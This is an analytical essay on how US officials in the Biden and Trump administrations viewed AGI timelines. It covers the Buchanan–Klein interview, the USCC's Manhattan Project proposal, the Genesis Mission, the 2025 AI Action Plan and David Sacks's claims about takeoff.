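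Buchanan disliked the term AGI. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a critical response to the episode, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that Buchanan defined it as a system able to do "almost any cognitive task a human can do". Buchanan's own phrase, "extraordinarily capable", sets no particular standard. A model that wrote software better than nearly any programmer but could not run a project for a month without supervision would fit that phrase without meeting the definition of AGI. If such a model were the best in the world in January 2029, Buchanan and someone who had understood him to be predicting AGI could reasonably disagree about whether he had been right.

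Listeners gave the forecast different dates. Klein spoke of perhaps the most transformative technology in human history arriving in two to three years, or between March 2027 and March 2028. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) described Buchanan as expecting transformative AI before the end of the decade. All these dates are very early by the standards of 2016, but the gap between early 2027 and the end of 2029 is most of a presidential term, a long time for an official deciding what to fund first.

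Buchanan's evidence was the trend lines he had watched from inside the White House. Forecasters who use this method plot successive models' test scores against time or compute, then extend the line. NSM-25's four drivers are in effect the reasons to expect the line to continue. The method had worked well for several years, and people who used it were less surprised by ChatGPT than others were. The trend can suggest roughly when a model will answer nearly every test question correctly, but the method's main weakness is that someone still has to judge whether such a model can also do a person's job.

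It is unclear how much working in the White House helped Buchanan predict AI progress. He could have known about some results before the public did, through the reports that the 2023 order required and the prerelease tests that some companies had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute run. But knowing results a few months early helps much more in predicting the next model than in predicting what will exist in 2028.

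Buchanan described Biden's policy as "a foundation" for something that would arrive after Biden's team left office and that the next team would have to deal with. NSM-25 is consistent with this, since most of its tasks created offices, tests and lists for later use. But a departing adviser would also describe unfinished work this way. Buchanan said the AI Safety Institute was meant to prepare the next team for success, "whether it was us or someone else", so the officials who set it up had not assumed they would be handing it to their opponents.

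### From one adviser to "the government"

The episode's title, which says that the government knows AGI is coming, goes much further than Buchanan did. A government can know this only if AGI is in fact coming and its officials believe so on good grounds. In March 2025 nobody could establish that AGI was coming. Even the White House that Buchanan had just left did not meet the second condition, because Sullivan, who was senior to him and had broad access to intelligence, thought early AGI was possible but would not call it certain. The president's memorandum had said that certain prediction was impossible.

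The belief was even weaker outside the White House. Sullivan told Labenz that some members of Congress understood how much AI could change, but that most did not yet treat it with enough urgency. He said the Pentagon had brilliant people who saw the promise and the risks, but that the institution was slow to adopt the technology.

By the time the episode came out, Buchanan no longer spoke for the government. On LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the interview was about the previous administration, and that the new one was deliberately breaking with what its predecessor had known and done. Another thought "the government" was too large and diffuse to know anything so complicated. Marcus thought the forecast was wrong, but he saw signs that the new administration believed it too. Elon Musk, then close to Trump, had endorsed the forecast, and Marcus supposed that David Sacks, Trump's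 chief adviser on AI, agreed.

The record shows only that at least one senior adviser under Biden considered extraordinarily capable AI likely by early 2029, and that the national security adviser considered transformative AI plausible enough in the near term to plan for. These views were a large change from 2016, but neither had become an official estimate.

### Marcus's objection

Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero". He listed abilities that he thought AGI would need and existing models lacked, including applying a general rule reliably to new cases. He cited a study of long multiplication in which a recent OpenAI model, o1-mini, made errors on numbers of around 20 digits. Anyone who understands the rule for multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough time and paper. A model that does well on short numbers and badly on long ones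 has probably learned something other than that rule.

His other requirements were reliable abstract reasoning, keeping track of individual people and things without making up facts about them, and understanding complex sentences. Marcus had published the same list in a 2001 book, and he now argued that problems unsolved for a quarter of a century were unlikely to all be solved within three years. He also pointed to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released after more than two years of expensive work and which many reviewers found disappointing. He took this as a sign that making models larger was bringing smaller gains. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, after what he called a slog.

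This was a serious case in March 2025, but it has held up poorly. By December 2026, progress had been much closer to Buchanan's trend lines than to a slog, and just over two years of Trump's term remained. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones whose failures Marcus listed.

Marcus's objection to how officials formed their beliefs does not depend on any model's performance. He complained that Klein gave little reason for his confidence beyond what people in industry and government had told him. He argued that AI companies, which need investors to believe AGI is close to justify their valuations, had persuaded many officials who were not technical experts. If he is right, an official's forecast is nearly the same evidence as a chief executive's, and hearing both should not make anyone much more confident than hearing one.

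Sullivan said he had met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories and had also sought out investors, academics, and technologists who were skeptical of AI. He came away less certain than Buchanan, as one would expect of someone who had heard both sides and could not settle the matter himself. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that demonstrations of AI systems had impressed him since early in his time in office. Demonstrations are better evidence than sales pitches, although companies can choose what to show.

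Marcus read Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility" in the interview as a welcome admission of doubt about timing. Klein then wrote to him suggesting that Buchanan had meant doubt about what to do, and Marcus added a note conceding that Klein might well be right. Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better, since Buchanan went on to say that one could see the technology coming soon without having a detailed plan for it.

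### Small policies for a large forecast

Buchanan was replying to Klein, who was frustrated that conversations about AGI started with something enormous and became vague when anyone asked what to do. Klein said that, by Buchanan's own account, the Biden administration had done very little to hold the technology back, relying on voluntary measures and asking only for safety data. He asked why, if AGI was so important and so close, there was so little to propose, apart perhaps from controls on chip exports.

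The gap between forecast and policy could mean that officials did not believe the forecast. A commenter on LessWrong made this argument, saying that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic steps such as nationalizing the companies or banning the work, and that a government that did neither had not understood the situation. But an official might accept the 10 percent and still think that nationalization would drive researchers abroad, give China the lead, or fail in Congress. Still, the argument makes it harder to treat Biden's policies as proof of a short timeline. Voluntary tests and a review of spying priorities are about what one would expect from an administration that thought AGI might be thirty years away and wanted to be careful.

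Buchanan replied that an official should understand what a policy will do before adopting it. He saw no contradiction in "draw[ing] the lines on the graph", concluding that the technology was coming soon, and still lacking a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip controls, which he considered worth having early because they would provide more time. The AI Safety Institute would give the next team a way to learn about new models, and that team could then decide how much to regulate.

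Buchanan's case for patience has considerable merit, since a rule written in 2024 for the systems of 2028 could easily have regulated the wrong thing. But the short timeline he forecast weakens it. If extraordinarily capable systems were two years away and Congress needed a year or more to pass a law, an administration that waited to see how things developed might have no time left to act.

The chip controls are also poor evidence of what the administration expected. Marcus claimed that they rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that officials had justified the controls by the chips' uses in nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He called the controls long overdue "independent of AGI considerations". Sullivan had given another reason in 2022, to keep as large a lead as possible.

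Critics on the left argued that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. An official waiting for AGI might, for example, neglect software that wrongly denies someone a loan today. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes this argument in *The AGI Mythology*, which cites Klein's episode. The criticism only partly fits the Biden team, since NSM-25 and its companion framework also covered discrimination, privacy and flawed outputs in systems that agencies already used.

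Lee, who had once worked for Klein, asked what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. Many people wanted them to, but Lee concluded in his title that nobody knew what to do. Sullivan's experience supports this. At Harvard, he asked his research assistants to find articles that examined the real risks and opportunities of AI in depth, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that there was not much to find. When Labenz asked him after the recording how the podcast could be more useful, Sullivan suggested describing the worst scenarios in as much concrete detail as possible, so that people in power would have specific threats to plan for and specific plans to consider.

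## The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI and what followed

The USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, released its annual report on November 19, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under NSM-25, issued less than four weeks earlier, agencies were to test private companies' models and speed up permits for data centers. The commission went much further by recommending that the government itself try to obtain AGI.

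### The proposal and its gaps

The strict definition of AGI in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* combines two different standards. The first requires a system to match people, and the second requires it to surpass the sharpest minds at everything, which is close to superintelligence. Software that did accounting as well as an ordinary accountant, read scans as well as an ordinary radiologist, and so on through every profession would meet only the first standard. Because the definition includes both, anyone running the program would have trouble saying when it had succeeded.

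To reach that goal, the commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can assign to an order.

A DX rating moves a buyer to the front of the queue. Suppliers must fill ordinary rated defense orders before commercial ones, and DX orders before both. If an electric utility, an Army base and an AGI data center with a DX rating all wanted a factory's one free slot to build a large transformer, the data center would get it. This priority could matter more than money to a company that had plenty of cash but could not get equipment.

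The commissioners gave no cost, target date or agency to run the program, and did not mention safety tests, loss of control or protection against theft. The short format does not fully explain these omissions, because other recommendations in the same list were precise. The commissioners wanted the director of national intelligence to assess within 180 days how well intelligence agencies could spot Chinese preparations for war, and the Commerce Department to tell Congress about certain export licenses within 30 days of granting them.

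Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained the proposal a little further in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February. He said the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies, much as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program relied on contractors, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront, and that he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government.

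Kuiken was right that companies did much of the wartime work. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the Army decided what DuPont built, and the government owned the plant. The commissioners did not say who would own an AGI that a company built under contract, or who could order the company to stop.

### Who was asking

Congress created the commission in 2000, when it gave China permanent normal trade relations and so lost its annual debate over China's trade status. Randall Schriver, a commissioner and former Pentagon official, joked in Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026) that Congress had wanted someone to watch two parties it did not trust, China and the administration. The four party leaders in Congress each pick three of the twelve members, so there are six Republicans and six Democrats. Schriver said the commission had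 always been hawkish and the rest of Washington had moved closer to its views.

All twelve members voted for the 2024 report. Kuiken called such consensus the commission's "secret sauce", because a senator can say that appointees of both parties approved an idea. But the vote was on the whole report, which covered topics from online shopping to Taiwan, and a member could support it while doubting that AGI was close. Kuiken later said he had worked on the AGI recommendation with two colleagues, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg.

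Helberg argued publicly for the project. In the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong quoted him as saying that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and he later became an under secretary of state.

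His historical argument is reasonable, but it contains no date, and it supports spending on adoption at least as well as it supports a race to AGI. Jeffrey Ding stresses in his work that being first to exploit a technology is different from being first to invent it.

### The missing evidence

The commissioners' chapter on technology, published separately as the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes China as spending heavily on AI but behind the United States, which led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Industry insiders put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. China was about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips. Some analysts thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models had reached about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March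 2023.

None of this is evidence that AGI was near, or that the Chinese government was trying to build it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, said in a comment quoted by the newsletter Transformer that, as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared in the report's 800 pages only in the recommendation. The commissioners had held six hearings that year, including one on emerging technologies, and heard from 59 witnesses. They had also received classified briefings, so they may have had information they could not publish.

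The journalist Garrison Lovely published the fullest criticism on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He had looked for evidence behind Helberg's claim about China and found none. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but its target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely put that at about $190 billion in current dollars, not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market. The target looks like industrial policy, and a country expecting AGI would presumably have aimed higher. Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, though the Soviet Union turned out to have only four.

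Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and to OpenAI as "a closed model". These show that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the text, but they are not evidence about when AGI will arrive. The 2017 plan he cited was seven years old and predated ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Lovely argued that a body proposing a wartime mobilization should have had to show that China was racing, though he did not claim to know that it was not.

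Helberg had not answered Lovely's request for comment when the article appeared. Kuiken's comments to Axios come closest to a reply. He said he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. In May 2025 he went further, telling an audience that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

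Kuiken was describing a precaution, and events gave him some support. Within days of the commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it said rivaled OpenAI's o1, which was about two months old. That is a much smaller gap than the one or two years given in the commission's own chapter. But the assumption that a rival is always hiding its best work cannot be disproved, because a lack of evidence fits it as well as evidence would. The same assumption would justify a crash program in any technology. DeepSeek's progress also does not show that Beijing has a program to build AGI, even though the company's founder says that AGI is the goal.

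### What would winning achieve?

In reply to Lovely's article, the essayist Gwern Branwen asked supporters of the race to suppose that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. "Then what?" he asked. Other countries would know that AGI was possible and would have strong reasons to copy or steal it. Unless Washington was willing to sabotage their programs, threaten them or buy them off, it would soon lose its lead. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years, partly because Soviet spies had copied the design.

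Gwern also relayed the impressions of physicist Steve Hsu, who had returned from meetings with Chinese officials, investors and researchers. Hsu, usually a believer in Chinese technology, found no interest in an AGI race. The people he met were confident that China could let the Americans go first, then catch up in a few years and sell the results more cheaply.

A more alarming objection came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. In a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that rivals would not sit still while the United States built a system that could dominate them. Their reasoning runs as follows:

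- A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, so the rivals would treat the attempt as a threat to their survival.
- They would see it coming, because satellites can spot a giant data center and spies can recruit its staff.
- Wrecking such a project is easier than matching it. A rival could begin with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs and end with missiles aimed at data centers or power plants.

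"Superintelligence Strategy" called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommended that the United States accept the standoff, deter others in the same way, and compete on chips and military adoption without openly bidding for superintelligence.

This argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe in a takeoff fast enough to make a short lead permanent. If they share the relaxed view Hsu described, they have no reason to risk war with a nuclear power over an American data center. The two objections to the commission's plan therefore conflict, since one is that China has little interest in AGI and the other is that it would bomb a data center to stop it. Both could be right if the American program itself changed Chinese leaders' minds, as Lovely feared.

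It is also unclear why the danger would be specific to a government project. A private company on the verge of superintelligence ought to frighten China nearly as much. Congress would add a public declaration of intent, which would make it harder for Chinese officials to tell their superiors that the Americans were only improving chatbots.

### The case for a government project

The best argument for the commission's idea, which the commissioners did not make, is that if AGI is coming soon anyway, the alternative to a government project is several companies racing one another with little oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research suggesting that without government help, companies may be unable to keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models. A single project could have that protection from the start. It would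 also have no domestic competitors, so it could more easily stop when a test went badly.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but she describes what a careful version would need. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major training run. A separate team would plan for theft of the model, a military threat, a rival's AGI or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The leadership would keep the option of abandoning a rapid build if nobody could show that it was safe.

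The commission's recommendation includes none of this. A program "dedicated to racing" would have trouble pausing, and a DX rating speeds up construction regardless of safety test results. The case for a centralized project is fairly strong if one expects AGI within a few years, but it supports a different project from the one the twelve commissioners approved.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital, but they thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo program, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society. The two programs differed partly in secrecy, since Apollo had a public goal and a public deadline, the end of the 1960s. Nobody in the government had set a public goal or deadline for AGI.

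### The commission moves on

Congress did not fund the program. Its main response to AGI in the following year was to create a Pentagon committee, through Section 1535, to study the subject.

The commission gave the idea little public attention after that. The German Marshall Fund's *Inside the 2025 US-China Economic and Security Commission Report* counts 28 recommendations in the commission's 2025 report. When Kuiken and another commissioner, Leland Miller, discussed the report in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, they talked mainly about export controls, supply chains and quantum computing, though Miller listed a Chinese AGI among nightmare scenarios, along with a Chinese cure for cancer. The second recommendation was in a classified annex on advanced technology competition with China. When the host, Jordan Schneider, jokingly asked whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken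 referred him to the annex.

Kuiken said that he and his colleagues had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. Schneider replied that they had not needed the government after all, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job. Private spending has far exceeded the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion today. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by a member of the commission's staff, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google alone put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025. But the comparison to the Manhattan Project had also been about who would control the result, and private spending did not settle that.

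The interview's one hint about timing is Schneider's description of the commission as concerned with problems two to five years away, to which neither guest objected. Applied to the 2024 recommendation, that range would put AGI between late 2026 and late 2029. But Schneider was speaking loosely, and the commissioners also look at supply chains and quantum computers over the same horizon without claiming to know when either problem will become critical.

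Luong's paper also undercuts Helberg's claim about China. She distinguishes AGI, as the commission defined it in 2024, from "general AI", the Chinese government's term for systems with broad abilities. English translations often render the Chinese phrase as "artificial general intelligence", although it does not imply human-level intelligence. An American reading a translated plan could easily mistake an effort to make factories more productive for a race to AGI. Luong describes China's strategy as a bet on cheap, open models in wide use rather than on "a single breakthrough model". She leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it has too few chips. As a staff paper, it does not bind the commissioners, but it provides the kind of research that the 2024 recommendation lacked.

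### The Genesis Mission

The Manhattan Project comparison lasted longer at the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew out of the original project. In April 2025 the department named 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers, which it hoped to have running by the end of 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI the next Manhattan Project. He was talking about land, power and buildings, and the 2027 target applied only to those.

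On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Energy Department to build a platform that connects its laboratories' supercomputers to the government's enormous collections of scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. For example, a materials scientist might ask an agent to propose a thousand alloys for a fusion reactor, simulate them, and send the best ten to a robotic laboratory.

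The wording invites the assumption that Trump had adopted the commission's plan a year late. The two have little in common beyond the name.

| | USCC proposal, November 2024 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win a race to AGI | Speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors |
| Money | New multiyear funding, amount not given | None in the order itself, which depends on what Congress appropriates |
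| Control | The executive branch, through contracts with companies; no agency named | The Energy Department, with the White House science adviser coordinating other agencies |
| Deadlines | None | A list of at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days; a working demonstration on one of them within 270 days |
| Legal force | Advice to Congress | Binding on agencies until a president revokes it |

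In December 2025 the Energy Department announced about $320 million in investments for the mission, roughly a thousandth of what the four technology companies spent on AI infrastructure that year. The department could not expect to beat them to AGI with that sum. It instead signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to bring their technology and expertise into the work. The companies kept control of their frontier models. Unlike in 1942, when it hired industry to build something that only the government wanted, the government was now mostly a customer and partner for something that industry was already building.

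The Genesis Mission is not a program to build AGI. Trump's order treats AI as a tool for doing science, and it neither mentions AGI nor assumes that AGI is possible. The mission could still contribute to AGI indirectly, since better chips and automated research would also help AI developers. NSPM-11 took up the mission again in June 2026.

The department's main target for the mission was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, an average growth of about 7 percent a year. That would be remarkable by historical standards, but very modest to anyone who expected AI to match the best human scientists before 2030. The target suggests that whoever set it was not planning around an early AGI, though it is not a forecast, since agencies choose targets they think they can meet.

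## The second Trump administration's first year and the AI Action Plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after he rescinded Biden's order on AI. The order gave senior officials 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" (quoted in Brookings, *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). It gave no timeline for AGI.

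Trump's officials said more over the following year about when transformative AI might arrive, but mostly in speeches, interviews and social media posts, where being wrong has few consequences for them.

### Vance in Paris and afterwards

Vice President JD Vance told other governments at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation might kill "a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* connects the speech to a view then common among administration officials, that people greatly overstated the dangers of AI's capabilities. The column was written after a new model had led officials to reconsider that view.

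That view concerns AI's risks, which are a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI within three years and still think it will be safe. In his speech, Vance used "taking off" to describe the growth of an industry, not takeoff in the forecasters' sense.

Vance was less dismissive in May, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published the month before in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence within months. He said this sort of thing worried him. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

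Vance was less worried about jobs. He noted that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but banks kept hiring tellers for slightly different tasks. The comparison holds for a machine that takes over part of a job, but not for AGI, which by definition could do the new tasks too. Vance endorsed no date for AGI. He took a very short timeline seriously enough to read about it and worry, but his expectations for the economy were those of someone who did not think AGI was close.

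### A race and three revolutions

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, one day after the 180-day deadline. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser as well as secretary of state. They wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. The plan has no finish line comparable to the moon landing. The closest equivalent is having "the largest AI ecosystem", which they wrote would let a country set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, but a country could hold that lead one year and lose it the next.

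The three officials promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". Taken literally, the first alone would meet the strict definition of transformative AI. But their examples were more modest, and included new materials, drugs and sources of energy, new forms of education and media, mathematical breakthroughs, and the reading of ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. More than a year earlier, researchers had used AI to read parts of scrolls charred by Vesuvius. The passage also gives no date for these changes, and the original Industrial Revolution took most of a century.

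The AI Action Plan promises that AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it", which fits poorly with AGI. If AI could do nearly every cognitive task as well as a person, at lower cost, employers would have a strong reason to replace many office workers, whatever the government preferred. The plan is less definite later on. It asks the Labor Department for a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", and it calls for money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. These are sensible preparations under uncertainty, but they don't show how much disruption officials expected.

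The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the plan's introduction or its three chapters of recommendations, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Commentators noticed immediately and disagreed about whether this was a fault. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the omission on the grounds that "AGI" has no clear definition and is irrelevant to the main policy questions. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called the plan "conspicuously silent" on both ideas and worried that the country would be unprepared for machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes.

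CNAS is right that officials can test whether a model helps with bioweapons without deciding whether it counts as AGI. But a government also needs some view of how capable AI will be in five years, whatever that AI is called, to decide how much to do now and how much can wait, and the AI Action Plan includes no such view.

They did not necessarily all think AGI was far off. The plan had to satisfy several departments and the technology industry, so there was good reason to avoid a contested word. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* observed that the plan pleased both AI safety groups and the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading opponent of AI regulation. A forecast would probably have displeased one or the other.

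### Passages that fit a short timeline

The AI Action Plan comes closest to giving a date in its section on frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It adds that the risks in American models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future".

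The first warning does not require AGI. The second assumes that the American lead is short. If adversaries will soon have whatever American companies have today, testing American models gives the government perhaps a year's notice of what it will face. But a short lead is hard to reconcile with the promise of unchallenged dominance in the plan's opening quotation from Trump. It also implies that if an American company built AGI, adversaries would soon have it too.

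The AI Action Plan called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for Biden's AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, compare American and Chinese systems, and look for back doors in foreign ones. This continued much of the work in NSM-25, without that memorandum's deadlines. Participation remained voluntary for companies.

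The plan also has a section on *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model, and *control*, which means keeping a model's behavior within set limits even if the model is unreliable. The plan acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky military research, and a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

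The plan gives a practical, military reason for this research. A commander cannot rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict, so the military needs better explanations before it can use AI where lives are at stake. People who expect superintelligence soon have also been asking for this research for years, but its inclusion does not by itself show that the drafters agreed with them. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss the loss of human control explicitly. The research would be useful for that problem too, and an official who was privately worried about it might have chosen the military argument because it was easier to get approved.

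Other passages in the AI Action Plan are mixed evidence of how soon the administration expected transformative AI. The plan called for data centers able to resist attacks by the most capable foreign governments, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". It also called for the intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign frontier projects and for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency. But it described AI as being at an "early stage" and compared the next advances to the arrival of large language models, a change of method whose timing nobody could plan. Officials who expected existing methods to produce AGI would have put less emphasis on finding new ones.

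*America's AI Action Plan* says that the bottleneck is the slow uptake of AI in large organizations, and not necessarily the availability of models or tools. Its main example is health care. The White House web page summarizing the plan makes the broader claim that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". Someone who holds this view can expect large benefits from AI even if the models stop improving. Most of the plan would still be worth doing in that case, including the sections on permits, power lines, training for electricians and government procurement.

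### Dean Ball's account

Dean Ball wrote most of the AI Action Plan as an adviser in the Office of Science and Technology Policy under Kratsios. He left the White House in August and described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. By late April the draft was already about 75 percent similar to the final version, and Ball had done most of the underlying research before he joined the government. The plan's omission of AGI therefore probably had nothing to do with the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August.

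Ball said he asked each agency to approve only the recommendations that concerned it, which he sent with the paragraph introducing them. The Commerce Department saw most of the plan because so many of the tasks were its own, while a smaller agency might have seen a page. The White House offices saw the whole plan about a month ahead, but the agencies received the full text only at the last minute. Ball wanted to prevent leaks and to stop every official in Washington from commenting on everything.

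The plan's sentence about three revolutions never went through the rounds of agency comment that an executive order usually faces. It is good evidence of what a few White House officials wanted to say, but much weaker evidence of what the departments believed. The plan also had less force than an order. Ball called it a "should" document, with more than 90 recommendations that agencies could carry out under their existing laws and budgets. Agencies could therefore start on it sooner, but nobody had to give anything up for it.

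Ball did not attribute any AGI forecast to his colleagues. He said many people in government were "genuinely pre-paradigmatic" about AI, meaning they had no settled way of thinking about it. He described a White House where everything ran on very short timescales and the chief of staff looked about ten days ahead. Someone working under those conditions may simply have no opinion about 2030, rather than a belief that AGI is distant.

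He also described Trump's objective for the plan as American AI dominance, adding, "That's it. Period." Ball thought this directness might make Republicans receptive to arguments about AI safety, because those arguments are ultimately about values and keeping people in control of machines. He said he had seen prominent Republicans thinking this way but did not name any.

### Sacks on the "Doomer narratives"

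Sacks' public statements were much more outspoken than the plan he had signed. On August 9, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

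According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He said the opposite was happening, and gave three observations:

- The leading models were clustering around similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.
- Companies kept leapfrogging each other with new versions, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".
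- Models were specializing in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks regarded this as very good news. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was one in which corporations and the state together used AI for censorship and control, and that five strong American companies would be harder to enlist than one. He expected open models to offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He also wrote that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

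The rest of the post is more cautious. Sacks praised the models' strong improvement, called the race "highly dynamic", and wrote that there was no guarantee the situation would last.

### Does close competition show that progress is slow?

His second observation, that companies were leapfrogging one another, is good evidence that no rapid takeoff had happened by August 2025. If one company had already entered a takeoff and was selling the results, its rivals could not have overtaken it a few months later. But hardly anyone had predicted a takeoff by then. Even *AI 2027*, one of the most alarming of the prominent forecasts, predicted one two years later.

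Close competition in 2025 is evidence against a later takeoff only if such competition is less likely when a takeoff is coming. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff by 2030, and thinks close competition in 2025 was 80 percent likely if a takeoff was coming and 90 percent likely if it was not. Seeing the competition should lower their estimate from 30 percent to about 28. To go down to 10 percent, they would have to have thought close competition was only about 23 percent likely if a takeoff was coming. That would mean believing that the leader usually pulls far ahead years before a takeoff, and Sacks gave no reason to believe this.

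The clustering of scores also does not show how fast the companies are progressing unless one knows how far behind the second company is in time. If it is always three months behind, the leader's ability will be about 19 percent greater if ability doubles every year, and eight times as great if it doubles every month. A takeoff might therefore first appear as a sudden spread in the scores, and Sacks had a point in watching for one. But a narrow spread could mean either that progress is slow or that rivals copy each other within weeks. Benchmarks also have a maximum score, so models near the top of a test look alike even if one is much more capable.

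It is better to measure speed directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that models can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 fell exactly on the exponential trend of earlier models. The same newsletter reported METR's caution that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. The trend might therefore have overstated how useful the models were, but it gave no sign that they were improving more slowly.

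Specialization is the weakest of the three observations. A company that wanted AI to speed up AI research would begin with coding and mathematics, two of the specialties Sacks listed. A model could be mediocre at unrelated tasks such as poetry and still help build its successor. It also matters little that models were, in Sacks's words, "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, because the company can give the AI the objective of building a better model and leave more and more of the work to it.

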